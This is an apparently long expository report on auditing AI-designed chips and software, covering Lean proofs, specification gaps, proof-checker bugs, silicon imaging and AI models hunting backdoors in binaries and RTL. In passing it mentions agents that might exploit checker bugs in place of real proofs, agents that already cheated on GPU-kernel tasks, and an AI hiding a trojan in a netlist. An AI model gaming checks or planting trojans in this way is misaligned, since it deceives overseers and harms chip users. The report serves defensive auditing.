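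The theorem still depends on assumptions, which seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* describes as the places where faults can still occur. It argues that checking a short list of assumptions takes far less work than reading thousands of lines of code. The list covers some hand-written assembly code, the code that starts the system, the interface to the machine, the hardware itself, and direct memory access (DMA), which lets a device such as a network card write to memory without going through the processor. A malicious device with unrestricted DMA could overwrite the kernel without contradicting the theorem, because one of the theorem's assumptions would have failed.

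When CakeML, a verified compiler, produces code for ordinary x86 or ARM processors, its correctness theorem has to assume that the processor works. Lööw, Kumar and colleagues (2019) removed much of this assumption in *Verified compilation on a verified processor* by connecting CakeML to Silver, a processor with its own correctness proof, so that one theorem covers the whole chain from compiler to processor. They ran their verified programs on an FPGA board, but Silver is a proof of concept and no replacement for a commercial processor. A theorem about a processor's description also can't rule out a defect in the physical board.

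### One model writes the circuit, specification and proof

Projects like seL4 took years of expert labour, so researchers have begun to ask how much of this work a language model can do for hardware. In *CktFormalizer*, Xiong, Han and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol design circuits in a language built inside Lean, and a separate program generated SystemVerilog from the designs. Lean immediately rejects some mistakes, such as adding an 8-bit signal to a 16-bit one, but a divider and a memory buffer that passed its checks still failed in simulation. The divider timed out, and the buffer incorrectly signalled whether it was full.

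In a pilot on 30 small textbook problems, the researchers also asked the model to prove that each circuit matched its specification. In one version, the model wrote the circuit, the specification and the proof in a single attempt. In the other, it could see what remained to be proved after each step and adjust its approach.

| Out of 30 problems | Single attempt | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit compiled | 23 | 30 |
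| Circuit passed simulation | 15 | 21 |
| Lean accepted the proof | 16 | 19 |
| Circuit passed a Yosys equivalence check | 21 | 22 |

The step-by-step version did better on every measure, but a difference of three accepted proofs across 30 problems could easily be chance. In the single attempts, Lean accepted 16 proofs but only 15 circuits passed simulation, so at least one circuit with an accepted proof failed its tests. The specification may have been wrong, or the error may have come from the translation into SystemVerilog, which the proofs don't cover. The tests may also have been at fault, since more circuits passed the equivalence check than passed simulation.

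Lean can accept a proof for a circuit that does the wrong thing. In a simple example from the same project, the circuit and its specification both add a and b, and Lean accepts the proof at once because the two are the same by definition. Xiong and colleagues chose this example to illustrate how a circuit connects to a specification. But if the task had been to subtract and a model had misread it, the model could have written the same two additions, and Lean would have accepted that proof too.

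Circuits designed in Lean also passed simulation less often. On the full set of 156 problems from which the pilot came, 83.3% passed, compared with 94.2% when the same model wrote SystemVerilog directly. NVIDIA's *CAKE* project had found that agents writing GPU kernels did better in the language that was easier to check, so the effect probably depends on the language and on how well the model knows it.

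Zheng and colleagues reach a similar view of the wider field in their October 2026 survey. Language models help most with interpreting specifications, suggesting assertions and tests, searching for proofs, and running other tools. Simulators and solvers still have to supply the evidence. The models remain weak at matching assertions to what the designers meant, and results on familiar benchmarks may not carry over to unseen designs. Large designs also contain more text than a model can practically handle at once. Requirements are often scattered across prose, tables and timing diagrams, and some are ambiguous, so even an expert may have to ask the designers.

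### Could proof replace human reading?

Verification takes up an estimated 60% to 70% of the cost and schedule of developing a chip, according to Zheng and colleagues. Complete proofs have been rare because writing them took so much skilled labour, so companies have relied on tests and on people reading the source. If AI systems can write proofs cheaply, that compromise may no longer make sense. An AI system could write the design and the proof, a checker could confirm the proof, and people would need to read only the specification. This would guarantee that the design meets its specification for every input, which reading the source has never done.

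The strongest support for this argument comes from mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, as 17 million lines of Lean. At 300 lines an hour, one person would need about 28 working years to read it. The proof was certified as correct the next day in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They established four things:

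- The statement was right. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts had examined it carefully.
- The code compiled. Dozens of people reported this, and they all obtained the same exported proof.
- The code proved that statement and no other. Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with a separate file that contained only the statement from Mathlib.
- The proof was valid. Lean's own kernel and several independent checkers accepted the exported version, which can't run any malicious code that the original files might contain.

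Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files compiled without errors, the main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms, and the independent checker nanoda processed the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

This shows that people can trust an enormous AI-written object without reading it, provided they know exactly what it proves. But a new chip seldom comes with a specification as easy to trust as the statement of the Riemann hypothesis. That statement is short, mathematicians had agreed on it for generations, and its definitions were in a library that people had checked for other reasons.

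Other recent proofs put their readers in a position closer to a hardware auditor's. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog, discusses an AI-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of a large branch of algebra. A reader has to understand about 5,600 lines of definitions just to know what the Lean version states. The post's author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked them all. In a case like this, someone still has to read the specification, though that takes less reading than the proof would.

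### When the specification misses the harm

A valid proof of the wrong statement can be mistaken for success. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean that is false because it applies to all natural numbers, and Lean counts 0 as one of them, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample. That mistake would soon come to light, since nobody could prove the statement. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous because the proof then goes through. Of 290 theorems that OpenAI had released with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the main result of the accompanying paper. OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did, but a reader who saw that Lean had accepted the code could easily have assumed so.

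The settings register has the same problem. The property is that if the lock is on, the register keeps its value. A circuit whose lock never turns on has this property, because the condition is never met, but anyone can change its settings. The specification needs a second property, that the first write turns the lock on. Even with both properties, the specification doesn't forbid a trojan that copies the settings to a public output. Trustworthy Systems likewise concedes that seL4's users may expect behaviour that the proved properties don't cover.

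Sharing a specification among many users reduces this risk, because any user may notice something missing. That is largely why people trust Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis, and it is the best argument for the property library that Guo and colleagues proposed. An auditor can also plant a harmless known fault in a copy of the design and check that the proof fails. If the proof still succeeds, the specification doesn't cover that kind of fault. Neither measure can show that a specification forbids every harm.

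The risk is greater when the AI system that designs a circuit also writes its specification, as in the *CktFormalizer* pilot. The remedy is an independent specification. In proof-carrying hardware, the buyer chooses the security properties before the supplier starts work. The Lean community did something similar by putting the statement in a separate file and comparing it with what Alpöge had proved. A company could keep its properties in a file that the designing agent can't edit.

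A model from another developer could write the properties, but that is a weaker safeguard than having them written by a person who knows what the chip is for, because different models can make the same mistake. All four models in the *NoTB* trial once agreed on a wrong circuit.

Auditors also need to check the explanation that comes with a design separately. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) examines how AI systems translate written mathematics into Lean, and finds that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow doesn't correspond to the written proof. A bad explanation doesn't make a theorem that Lean has accepted false, but readers can't treat Lean's acceptance as evidence that the written argument is right. An AI system's account of why its circuit is safe may likewise differ from what it has proved.

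Bastounis and colleagues also prove that translating ambiguous mathematical text faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no computer program can solve in every case. This rules out a perfect automatic translator, but engineers can still settle what a particular requirement means, and they can often avoid the difficulty by writing the properties formally from the start.

### When the checker is wrong

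A proof assistant's kernel is kept small so that people can examine it closely, but Lean's kernel has still had bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers, which an AI system had helped to produce. Lean accepted the disproof because of an error in its kernel. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Lean's developers wrote a fix within an hour of receiving a short demonstration of the error. A week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker, also accepted the false proof because of a separate bug, which nanoda's developers had already fixed.

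The trusted base also includes software outside the kernel. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) describes a bug in how Lean handled text that could make a nonsensical proof appear to have passed. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, the version in which the Riemann proof was compiled. Independent checkers work on an exported copy of the proof and don't depend on that part of Lean, so a pass from them is much better evidence than Lean's own display.

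*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) attributes the cluster of discoveries to AI models, which had become very good at finding such bugs. Some people feared that an agent might exploit a bug instead of writing a difficult proof. Breitner had not seen an agent do this unless it was told to look for bugs. But agents have already cheated when writing GPU kernels, so it would be unwise to assume they won't cheat on proofs.

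One response is to use more checkers, because a false proof has to get past every one that an auditor runs. Diverse double-compiling relies on similar reasoning. Lean's developers now maintain a public comparison of 36 checkers. In the Collatz case, a false proof got past two checkers, but this took two unrelated bugs and an out-of-date copy of one program. According to de Moura, OpenAI later helped to find several more errors in the official kernel, and nanoda caught all of them.

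Another is to prove that the checker is correct. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) introduces con-leche, a checker written in Lean with a proof that it can't accept a contradiction. It is also fast, checking all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds. The proof assumes that a standard form of set theory is consistent, which few mathematicians doubt. The proof doesn't cover the compiler that turns con-leche into a binary, so the developers wrote a second version, con-ron, in Rust and proved that it follows the same checking method. To go unnoticed, a compiler bug would now have to affect both versions in the same way.

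These proofs are partly circular. Claude wrote both the con-leche checker and its proof under Breitner's close supervision, and Lean's official kernel checked that proof. Claude also found the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). If con-leche had been the only checker, one company's models would have written both the Riemann proof and the program that checked it. Several of the other checkers were written by third parties in different programming languages, so the Riemann result doesn't depend on con-leche alone.

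Hardware proofs have a larger trusted base than proofs in pure mathematics. Besides the checker, an auditor has to trust a definition of what Verilog means and the tool that translates a circuit into that definition. Running 36 Lean checkers won't reveal a translation error, because they would all receive the same mistranslated circuit. Translating the circuit with two independent tools would help, as would comparing the translation with the original in simulation, since the *CktFormalizer* results show that tests can still find problems after a proof has passed.

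### Outside the model

A proof about RTL or a netlist assumes that every signal is a clean 0 or 1 that arrives on time. Like an equivalence check, it therefore misses timing faults and information leaked through power use, so a circuit can pass the two-copy test for secrecy and still have these problems. Researchers can extend the model to include some of these effects, for example by treating response time as another public output, but the proof will still miss any effect they didn't think to add.

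More checkers and better specifications don't help with a change made after the proof. If a factory adds a few gates to the layout, every theorem about the original netlist remains true, but that netlist no longer describes the chip.

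## Checking layouts and finished chips

The layout is the last design file before a chip is made. Design tools can check it automatically, but once the chip is made, an auditor has to examine the silicon itself.

### From netlist to masks

A layout tool usually places the largest blocks of the netlist, such as memories, first. It then places the standard cells, which are small ready-made gates that sit in rows. The wires run through several layers of metal, joined by short vertical connections called vias.

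The tool also changes the circuit as it works. For example, it swaps weak gates for stronger ones and adds buffers to drive signals along long wires. The output netlist therefore differs from the input netlist.

The design company then sends the factory a file of shapes, usually in a format called GDSII. The factory uses it to make masks, the patterned plates for printing each layer onto the silicon. On modern chips, one layer may need several masks because its shapes are too close together to print all at once.

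### What the routine checks compare

Before sending the file, engineers run the two checks that the Cornell students ran on their adder, plus one for timing.

The design-rule check looks only at widths and spacings, so a trojan passes if its shapes obey the rules.

The layout-versus-schematic check reports an extra or swapped gate as a mismatch with the netlist, unless the netlist contains the same change. The netlist normally comes from the layout tool, so gates that an AI system adds during layout may appear in both files. Engineers can catch these additions with an equivalence check between the final netlist and the RTL.

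Timing analysis adds up the delays along each path between registers. If a path in the adder takes 0.80 nanoseconds and the limit is one nanosecond, an extra gate that adds 0.05 nanoseconds still leaves it under the limit. An engineer could notice the change by comparing the result with an earlier report, but delays often shift by small amounts when the layout tool runs again.

| Change to the layout | Design rules | Layout versus schematic | Timing |
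|---|---|---|---|
| Two wires too close together | Fails | Passes unless they touch | Usually passes |
| One gate swapped for another of the same size | Passes | Fails | Usually passes |
| Extra gates, in the layout only | Passes if well drawn | Fails | Passes if paths stay within the limit |
| Extra gates, in the layout and the netlist | Passes if well drawn | Passes | Passes if paths stay within the limit |

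Someone could also alter the file after it has passed every check. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) recommends authenticating the file when the company submits it, restricting access to it and logging every change. These precautions cost less than inspecting silicon.

### AlphaChip and the placing of blocks

The best-known AI system for layout is Google's AlphaChip, which places the large blocks, or macros. It divides the chip area into a grid and places one macro at a time. A conventional program then arranges groups of standard cells around the macros and calculates a score from the wire length, density and wiring congestion. AlphaChip gets a higher reward for a lower score, and over many attempts it learns which positions work well.

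AlphaChip's developers reported in *Nature* in 2021 that it could produce layouts in under six hours that matched or beat human ones. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues ran their own tests and questioned this claim in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023). Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that those tests had left out pre-training, in which the system practises on other blocks. They also objected that the tests used 26 processes to gather experience instead of 512, stopped training too early and relied on older chip technologies. On one open-source processor, AlphaChip had needed 48 hours without pre-training to approach the results it could reach in six hours with pre-training.

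Cheng and colleagues repeated their tests to answer these criticisms. For a version updated in 2025, they used Google's pre-trained model, 256 processes, twice the suggested number of training rounds and some 7-nanometre circuits. AlphaChip still did worse than both human experts and simulated annealing, a decades-old method that tries random moves and mostly keeps the helpful ones. Yet annealing used far less computing power than AlphaChip.

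Google's evidence is harder for outsiders to check. Goldie and colleagues describe a blind internal comparison in 2020 in which AlphaChip beat one leading commercial program on 13 blocks, lost on four and tied on three. It beat another on 15 blocks, lost on one and tied on four. The software licences forbid a public comparison.

In 2024, Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* reported that every TPU generation since 2020 had included AlphaChip layouts. Goldie and colleagues count 10 in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p and 25 in the next generation, Trillium, plus seven in Google's Axion processors. The chipmaker MediaTek has also adapted the method for its own chips. Google's engineers evidently found the layouts good enough to manufacture, but another method might have done as well or better. According to Cheng and colleagues, the original data and code were still not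 fully available in November 2025.

This dispute matters little to an auditor. A badly placed block can make a chip slower, larger or less efficient, but it doesn't change the logic, and the usual checks can confirm that the logic is unchanged. An edit to the circuit itself needs more scrutiny. *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models* reported in November 2026 that OpenAI's models had optimised circuits used in its Jalapeño chip.

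### Unreadable radio circuits

The shape of the metal in a radio-frequency circuit determines which frequencies the circuit passes or blocks and how much it radiates, whereas a wire in an adder can take almost any route as long as the signal arrives on time. Engineers have traditionally built radio-frequency circuits from familiar shapes such as coils and straight lines.

AI systems can search a much wider range of shapes. *Researchers used deep learning and an evolutionary algorithm to design chips* describes work by Karahan, Liu and colleagues at Princeton and the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. A neural network predicts how a shape will behave, and an evolutionary algorithm varies the shapes and keeps the promising ones. The resulting shapes look random. "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better," the lead researcher, Kaushik Sengupta, says in The Engineer's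 *AI confounds humans with improved chip designs*.

The approach has attracted a grant of nearly $10 million for a project that Sengupta directs, according to Princeton University's *Princeton will lead U.S. effort to design better chips for wireless communication* (2025). USC Viterbi's *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (2026) describes another automated method, which takes days instead of months and produces chips that look like QR codes.

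A circuit that nobody can read may still be easy to check. A radio filter, for example, has only a few connections and a short specification listing the frequencies it should pass and block. Engineers can simulate its shape with a conventional program that solves the equations of electromagnetism, then have the filter made and measure its output at each frequency. The Princeton and Madras team had a handful of its designs made, and they worked.

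A passive piece of metal also has no registers, so it can't count clock ticks or wait for a password as a digital trojan can. The main risk is unwanted behaviour in conditions nobody measured, such as radiating at a frequency outside the tested range. The neural network's prediction isn't enough on its own, because a search for high-scoring shapes will also find shapes the network scores too highly. In a digital circuit, by contrast, an engineer may recognise every gate, but there are often far too many inputs to test.

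### Comparing silicon with the layout

To inspect a finished chip, a laboratory removes the package, often with acid, and exposes the layer it wants to see by etching, polishing or firing ions at the surface. A scanning electron microscope then photographs the layer in small tiles. Software stitches the tiles together and identifies the wires, vias and gates.

Errors can enter at every step. *SoK: From Silicon to Netlist and Beyond* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026) reviews 187 papers on recovering and analysing circuits from hardware. Uneven etching can leave residue or destroy part of a layer, and dust can hide important features. Image-recognition programs tuned to one chip often do badly on another. *Overcoming Data Scarcity and Confidentiality in Hardware Assurance via Synthetic Generation* (2026) reports that deep learning separates the parts of an image better than older methods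 do, but that noise and complex structures still make it hard to do accurately.

The task is easier for an auditor who has the layout, because the software only has to confirm that each cell looks as it should. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Moos and colleagues (2023) tested this on four chips that Moos had designed, each from a different generation of technology. They couldn't add trojans to finished chips, so Moos altered the design files. The rest of the team looked for the differences without knowing what or where they were.

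Each chip differed from the altered file in ten places. In four, the chip had a logic cell where the file showed only filler, as if someone had added a cell. In the other six, the chip and the file had different logic cells, as if someone had replaced one. The team removed the silicon from the back of the chip and photographed the lowest layer, which contains the cells. A program searched for added cells by looking for vias where there should have been only filler. It searched for replaced cells by comparing each cell with a reference picture of its type.

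| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells on the chip | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| False alarms for added cells | 0 | 0 | 4 | 17 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms for replaced cells | 136 | 6 | 11 | 343 |
| Hours of imaging | 34 | 23 | 53 | 36 |

The researchers found 37 of the 40 changes among 3.4 million cells, with 517 false alarms, few enough to check by hand. On the 28-nanometre chip, a person would have to look at 367 flagged cells to find the seven real changes, which would take about six hours at a minute per cell.

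The three missed changes are a bigger concern. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains that, on the smallest chip, a speck of dust or a hair can hide a whole row of cells. The researchers hoped to raise the detection rate with a clean room, a better microscope and better software.

The perfect scores on the three older chips also come from only 18 replaced cells. A method that misses 15% of such changes would still find all 18 about one time in 20. Moos chose the positions at random, whereas an attacker would probably choose changes that are hard to see.

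Even the smallest of these chips uses old technology. Karadağ and colleagues found that most published work on recovering circuits from chips covers technologies introduced between 1999 and 2010. Only four papers cover the type of transistor that manufacturers adopted around 2012, and none covers the type that began to replace it around 2022.

### Cells that look alike

Dorschel and colleagues analysed the same images with a different method and found all the replaced cells, including the three that the first team had missed. For each type of cell, their program compares up to 50 examples and records where the vias usually are. It then flags a cell if its vias fit another type better than the type named in the layout.

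The new method raised fewer false alarms than the older one on two of the chips, with 30 instead of 136 at 90 nanometres and 91 instead of 343 at 28. It raised slightly more at 40 nanometres, with 16 instead of 11. On the 65-nanometre chip, it raised more than 5,000 because bright spots in the images looked like vias, while the older method raised only six. The researchers therefore suggest using both methods.

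The researchers also found that some cells with different functions looked identical or nearly identical in the images, in all four cell libraries. They showed in design files that an attacker could exploit this to disable a processor's security checks. Better software can't fix this problem, and sharper pictures of the same features won't distinguish two cells that have the same pattern.

Designers can address this by avoiding any cell that has such a lookalike. If an attacker then puts one of those cells into the chip, it will replace a cell that looks different, so the microscope can reveal the change. Excluding nine types of cell from a 28-nanometre design increased its area by only 0.013% and its power use by 0.022%, and worsened its timing by 0.047%.

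Some changes don't alter any shapes. In 2013, Becker and colleagues described trojans that alter only the doping of transistors, meaning the small amounts of other elements that control how silicon conducts. Optical inspection can't detect such a change. A year later, Sugawara and colleagues showed that electron microscopy can reveal differences in doping.

That answered the claim that these trojans were invisible, but finding one in a large chip is still hard. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) puts the cost of taking good images of the contact layer, just above the transistors, at 16 times the cost for a metal layer. Dorschel and colleagues likewise expect consistent images of doping across a whole chip to be expensive and difficult to produce.

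### One chip examined, the others assumed

These methods destroy the chip they examine, so the auditor never inspects the chips that customers will use. This matters less if somebody has altered a mask, because the mask prints the same pattern on every chip. Sampling is much less effective if somebody has altered or substituted only some of the chips.

Suppose 1% of a large batch is bad. Ten randomly chosen chips have less than a 10% chance of including a bad one. For a 95% chance, the auditor would need to destroy 299 chips. If each took 36 hours to image, as the 28-nanometre chip did, one microscope would have to run continuously for nearly 15 months. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) describes thorough screening of every part as infeasible, even though a few bad ones can do great harm.

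### Infrared light through the back

Silicon becomes transparent to infrared light at wavelengths of about 1,000 to 1,100 nanometres. Huang (2023), in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, uses this transparency to photograph a chip through its back while it is still attached to a circuit board. The equipment is fairly simple, consisting of infrared LEDs, suitable lenses and an ordinary digital camera with its infrared filter removed. The method works only if the package leaves the back of the silicon exposed, as many packages in mobile devices do.

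Huang's sharpest picture has a resolution of about 1.13 microns per pixel. A typical logic gate in 28-nanometre technology is 0.8 microns tall, which is too small for the camera to show clearly. The pictures are still sharp enough to count memories and other large blocks, and to measure a memory's size to within a few rows or columns. They could therefore reveal an extra block of memory, but would probably miss the single-cell changes in the Bochum study. High-energy X-rays can show individual transistors without damaging the chip, but they need a light source the size of a building.

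Huang suggests combining infrared inspection with a circuit that tests itself. A trojan might be too small to show up in an infrared image, but to pass the self-test it would need extra logic to fake the right answers. By Huang's rough estimate, a well-designed test could force a trojan in a 28-nanometre chip to take up several square microns, enough to change how the chip reflects infrared light. This estimate comes from a calculation rather than a trial on an altered chip.

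### Power and timing fingerprints

A chip's electrical behaviour can also reveal a change. Extra gates use some power even when idle, and a gate connected to an existing path slightly slows the signals on that path. A tester can measure the power use or path delays of a known good chip, then look for chips that differ from it.

Normal variation between chips makes small changes hard to detect. If an extra gate slows a 0.80-nanosecond path by 0.02 nanoseconds, but unaltered chips already differ by 0.04 nanoseconds, one measurement of that path can't show whether the gate is there. *Two Countermeasures* reports that such comparisons can typically detect only trojans at least a ten-thousandth to a thousandth the size of the design. In a chip with 1.47 million cells, that is about 150 to 1,500 cells.

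The tester also needs a trustworthy reference chip. A laboratory can measure a few chips, destroy them to confirm that they match the layout, and then judge the remaining chips against those measurements. Dorschel and colleagues recommend routine electrical testing because it is cheap and doesn't damage the chip, but only in addition to physical inspection.

### When the layout itself is dishonest

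Imaging shows whether the silicon matches the layout, so it can't reveal a trojan that was already in the layout. Puschner and colleagues assume that the original layout contains no backdoors. Dorschel and colleagues make the same assumption, so their method doesn't cover dishonest employees, compromised design tools or malicious blocks from outside suppliers. If an AI system puts a trojan into the netlist before layout, the trojan will appear in both the layout and the silicon, and even perfect imaging would find no mismatch.

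An auditor could in principle avoid relying on the layout by recovering a netlist from the images and checking it for equivalence with the RTL. However, Karadağ and colleagues consider fully automatic recognition unrealistic, so people would have to correct the result by hand. The published research is also hard to build on. Karadağ and colleagues examined all 30 tools, datasets and other materials that researchers in the field had released, and could reproduce the main results with only seven.

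## AI systems as readers of binaries and circuits

An auditor who has recovered a netlist from a chip, or received a binary without its source, still has to work out what the circuit or program does. This is slow, expert work, and language models can now do some of it for a few dollars a file. They can judge whether the file is safe or rewrite it in a readable form. A wrong verdict does far more damage than a wrong rewrite, because a conventional program can check a rewritten circuit, but no comparable check exists for a verdict.

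### From bytes to a verdict

A disassembler, a simple and reliable tool, turns the nine bytes of the function `add` back into three instructions. A decompiler then produces a line such as `return DAT_00104010 + param_1`. An AI reviewer runs these tools itself from the command line, reads the output and decides what to look at next.

It then has to trace the data to find out where `param_1` comes from and what can change the stored number. Few operations are harmful in themselves. A server can legitimately run a system command that its administrator has set up, but if a stranger on the network can supply the command, the server has a backdoor. The reviewer finishes with a verdict and, if it has found something, the address of the suspicious function, so that a person can check it.

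Grabowski and colleagues describe how Claude Opus 4.5 examined a web server to which they had added a backdoor of this kind:

1. It identified the main program and the 26 libraries that came with it.
2. It searched the files for suspicious text and found nothing useful.
3. It listed the outside functions that each library used, and noticed that one library could run system commands.
4. It found the function responsible and decompiled it.
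5. It confirmed that the main program really called this function.

The search took less than five minutes. It helped that the function's name had survived in the library. The name mentioned debugging, which the model's output gave as a reason for suspicion. A real attacker could choose a less suspicious name or remove it.

### BinaryAudit

The web server is one of the tasks in BinaryAudit, a benchmark that Grabowski and colleagues at the software company Quesma published in February 2026. They added backdoors by hand to four open-source network programs and compiled the results. The agents get the binary and free analysis tools, including the decompiler Ghidra, but no source code. In most tasks, an agent passes only if it gives the address of the right function. The backdoors are simple enough that a skilled human analyst could find them fairly easily.

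Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?* ranks 26 models on 33 tasks. In 19 tasks the file has a backdoor, in eight it is clean, and the other six test whether a model can operate the tools. The table shows some of the scores on the 19 backdoor tasks.

| Model | Released | Backdoors found |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 49% |
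| GPT-5.2-Codex, extra-high reasoning | December 2025 | 46% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 21% |
| GPT-5.4, extra-high reasoning | March 2026 | 18% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex, standard setting | December 2025 | 9% |

The best score more than doubled in 11 months, but the settings matter as much as the model. GPT-5.2-Codex found five times as many backdoors when it had more time to reason. GPT-5.4's poor result may also reflect the set-up more than the model. Quesma's *BinaryAudit / gpt-5.4-xhigh* shows that GPT-5.4 failed a third of its runs on some simple decompiling tasks and took about 50 minutes on a task that Gemini 3.1 Pro finished in four.

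The most instructive failure involves dnsmasq, a program that assigns addresses to the devices on a network. Grabowski and colleagues added seven lines that ran any command arriving in a certain kind of network message, and didn't try to hide them. Claude Opus 4.6 found the right function and saw that it ran system commands. But dnsmasq also has a legitimate feature that runs the administrator's scripts, and the model assumed it was looking at that feature and moved on without checking where the command came from.

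The final verdict contained nothing about this function, but a list of everything the reviewer had considered and dismissed would have included it, so an auditor should ask for that list.

Models also raise false alarms. Gemini 3 Pro reported that a server would execute one of its numerical settings as a command. According to the source code, the server checked that the setting was a number and never executed it. Across all the models, 28% of the runs on clean files ended in a false alarm.

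The benchmark leaves out programs written in Go because the free tools can't handle them. Ghidra took 40 minutes to load a 50-megabyte Go web server and then produced incorrect output, while a commercial decompiler took five minutes and decompiled it correctly. The scores therefore apply mainly to C programs, which are easier to decompile.

The BinaryAudit results are also old. In late November 2026, the ranking still included no model released after March, although models had become much better at related work. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported in May that GPT-5.5 had completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in two of ten attempts, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in three of ten. No earlier model had completed it. Current models would probably find many more of the backdoors in BinaryAudit, but being better at attacking networks doesn't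 guarantee that they would raise fewer false alarms.

A high score for a new model would need careful interpretation too, because the tasks are public and the model may have seen the answers in training. *ICALL-BENCH* (2026), a newer test of how well models reason across several functions in a binary, keeps its answers secret so that agents can't look them up during the test.

### Ten bad files among 10,000

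Half of the BinaryAudit tasks or more contain a backdoor, but very few ordinary files do. Suppose an auditor has 10,000 files, of which 10 are bad, and uses a reviewer with Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores of 49% detection and 17% false alarms:

- True alarms: 10 × 0.49 = 4.9
- False alarms: 9,990 × 0.17 ≈ 1,698

The auditor gets about 1,700 alarms, of which about five are real. An expert spending an hour on each would need about ten months of full-time work to check them all. The other five bad files are among the roughly 8,300 that the reviewer passed.

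An alarm from this reviewer nearly triples the odds that a file is bad (0.49 ÷ 0.17 ≈ 2.9), but that only raises odds of one in a thousand to about three in a thousand. A pass changes the odds less, cutting them by about 40%. If the auditor already had good reason to suspect a file and put the chance that it was bad at one in two, an alarm would raise that chance to about three in four. A reviewer like this is therefore more useful for investigating a few suspicious files than for screening everything.

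Grabowski and colleagues want a false-alarm rate below 0.001%, or fewer than one in every 100,000 clean files. GPT-5.2-Codex had a rate of 0% on the benchmark, but three runs on each of eight clean files are too few to show that it meets this target. A reviewer that wrongly flagged 10% of clean files would still have about an 8% chance of raising no false alarms in 24 independent runs. Repeated runs on the same file aren't really independent, and if only the eight files count, the chance rises to 43%.

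A 10% rate would produce about 1,000 false alarms in the example. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 0.001%, a tester would need to check about 300,000 clean files without a false alarm.

The 17% for Gemini 3.1 Pro is just as uncertain, since it represents four failures in 24 runs, according to Quesma's *BinaryAudit / gemini-3.1-pro-preview*. The same clean files cost about a dollar each to examine, so the batch of 10,000 would cost around $10,000, which is probably much less than checking the alarms would cost.

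Unlike the agents in BinaryAudit, an auditor checking an AI system's edit usually has the earlier binary. Comparing the two versions could narrow the search from thousands of functions to the few that changed. The benchmark doesn't measure how much this would help.

### Language models as trojan detectors

Language models can read RTL more easily than binaries because RTL keeps the designers' names and structure. But a model that relies on those clues may perform worse when they change.

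*TrojanWhisper* (Faruque, Jamieson and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 14 small designs, each containing a trojan and based on one of three ordinary circuits of between 52 and 768 lines. The models got a list of typical warning signs, such as unusual counters and conditions that are rarely met, and had to identify the trojan's trigger or payload. The researchers then had a language model rename the variables, add redundant logic and rearrange the code without changing what the circuit did, and ran the test again.

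| Model | Trojans found, original code | Trojans found, altered code | False alarms, original and altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14 of 14 | 14 of 14 | 0 and 0 |
| GPT-4o | 14 of 14 | 12 of 14 | 0 and 0 |
| Llama 3.1 | 14 of 14 | 12 of 14 | 4 and 6 |

The models also became worse at locating the trojan. When GPT-4o flagged lines as part of a trigger, it was right 98% of the time on the original code and 86% on the altered code. For payloads, its accuracy fell from 32% to 20%. These are old models, and a loss of two trojans out of 14 could easily be chance, but all three models lost accuracy on payloads.

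The bigger problem is that every design contained a trojan. The false alarms in the table are extra trojans that a model reported in an infected design, so the test doesn't measure how often a model would flag a clean one. Gemini 1.5 Pro could therefore have a high false-alarm rate in practice despite its perfect scores.

In *TrojanLoC*, Xiao and colleagues did include clean designs. They used a language model trained on RTL to turn each piece of code into a list of numbers, then trained a separate classifier to recognise trojans from those numbers, rather than prompting the language model for a verdict. A second classifier judged single lines, using the neighbouring lines as context. Beforehand, a script removed comments about trojans and replaced revealing variable names so that neither classifier could rely on keywords.

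The best version had an F1 score of 0.99 for whole modules and 0.89 for the lines that belonged to trojans. GPT-4o, which the researchers simply asked whether each module contained a trojan, scored 0.96 for modules. Leaving out the neighbouring lines lowered the score for trojan lines to 0.81. The researchers suggest using each line's score to rank lines for a human reader, because the real trojan lines consistently appeared in the top 3% to 5%.

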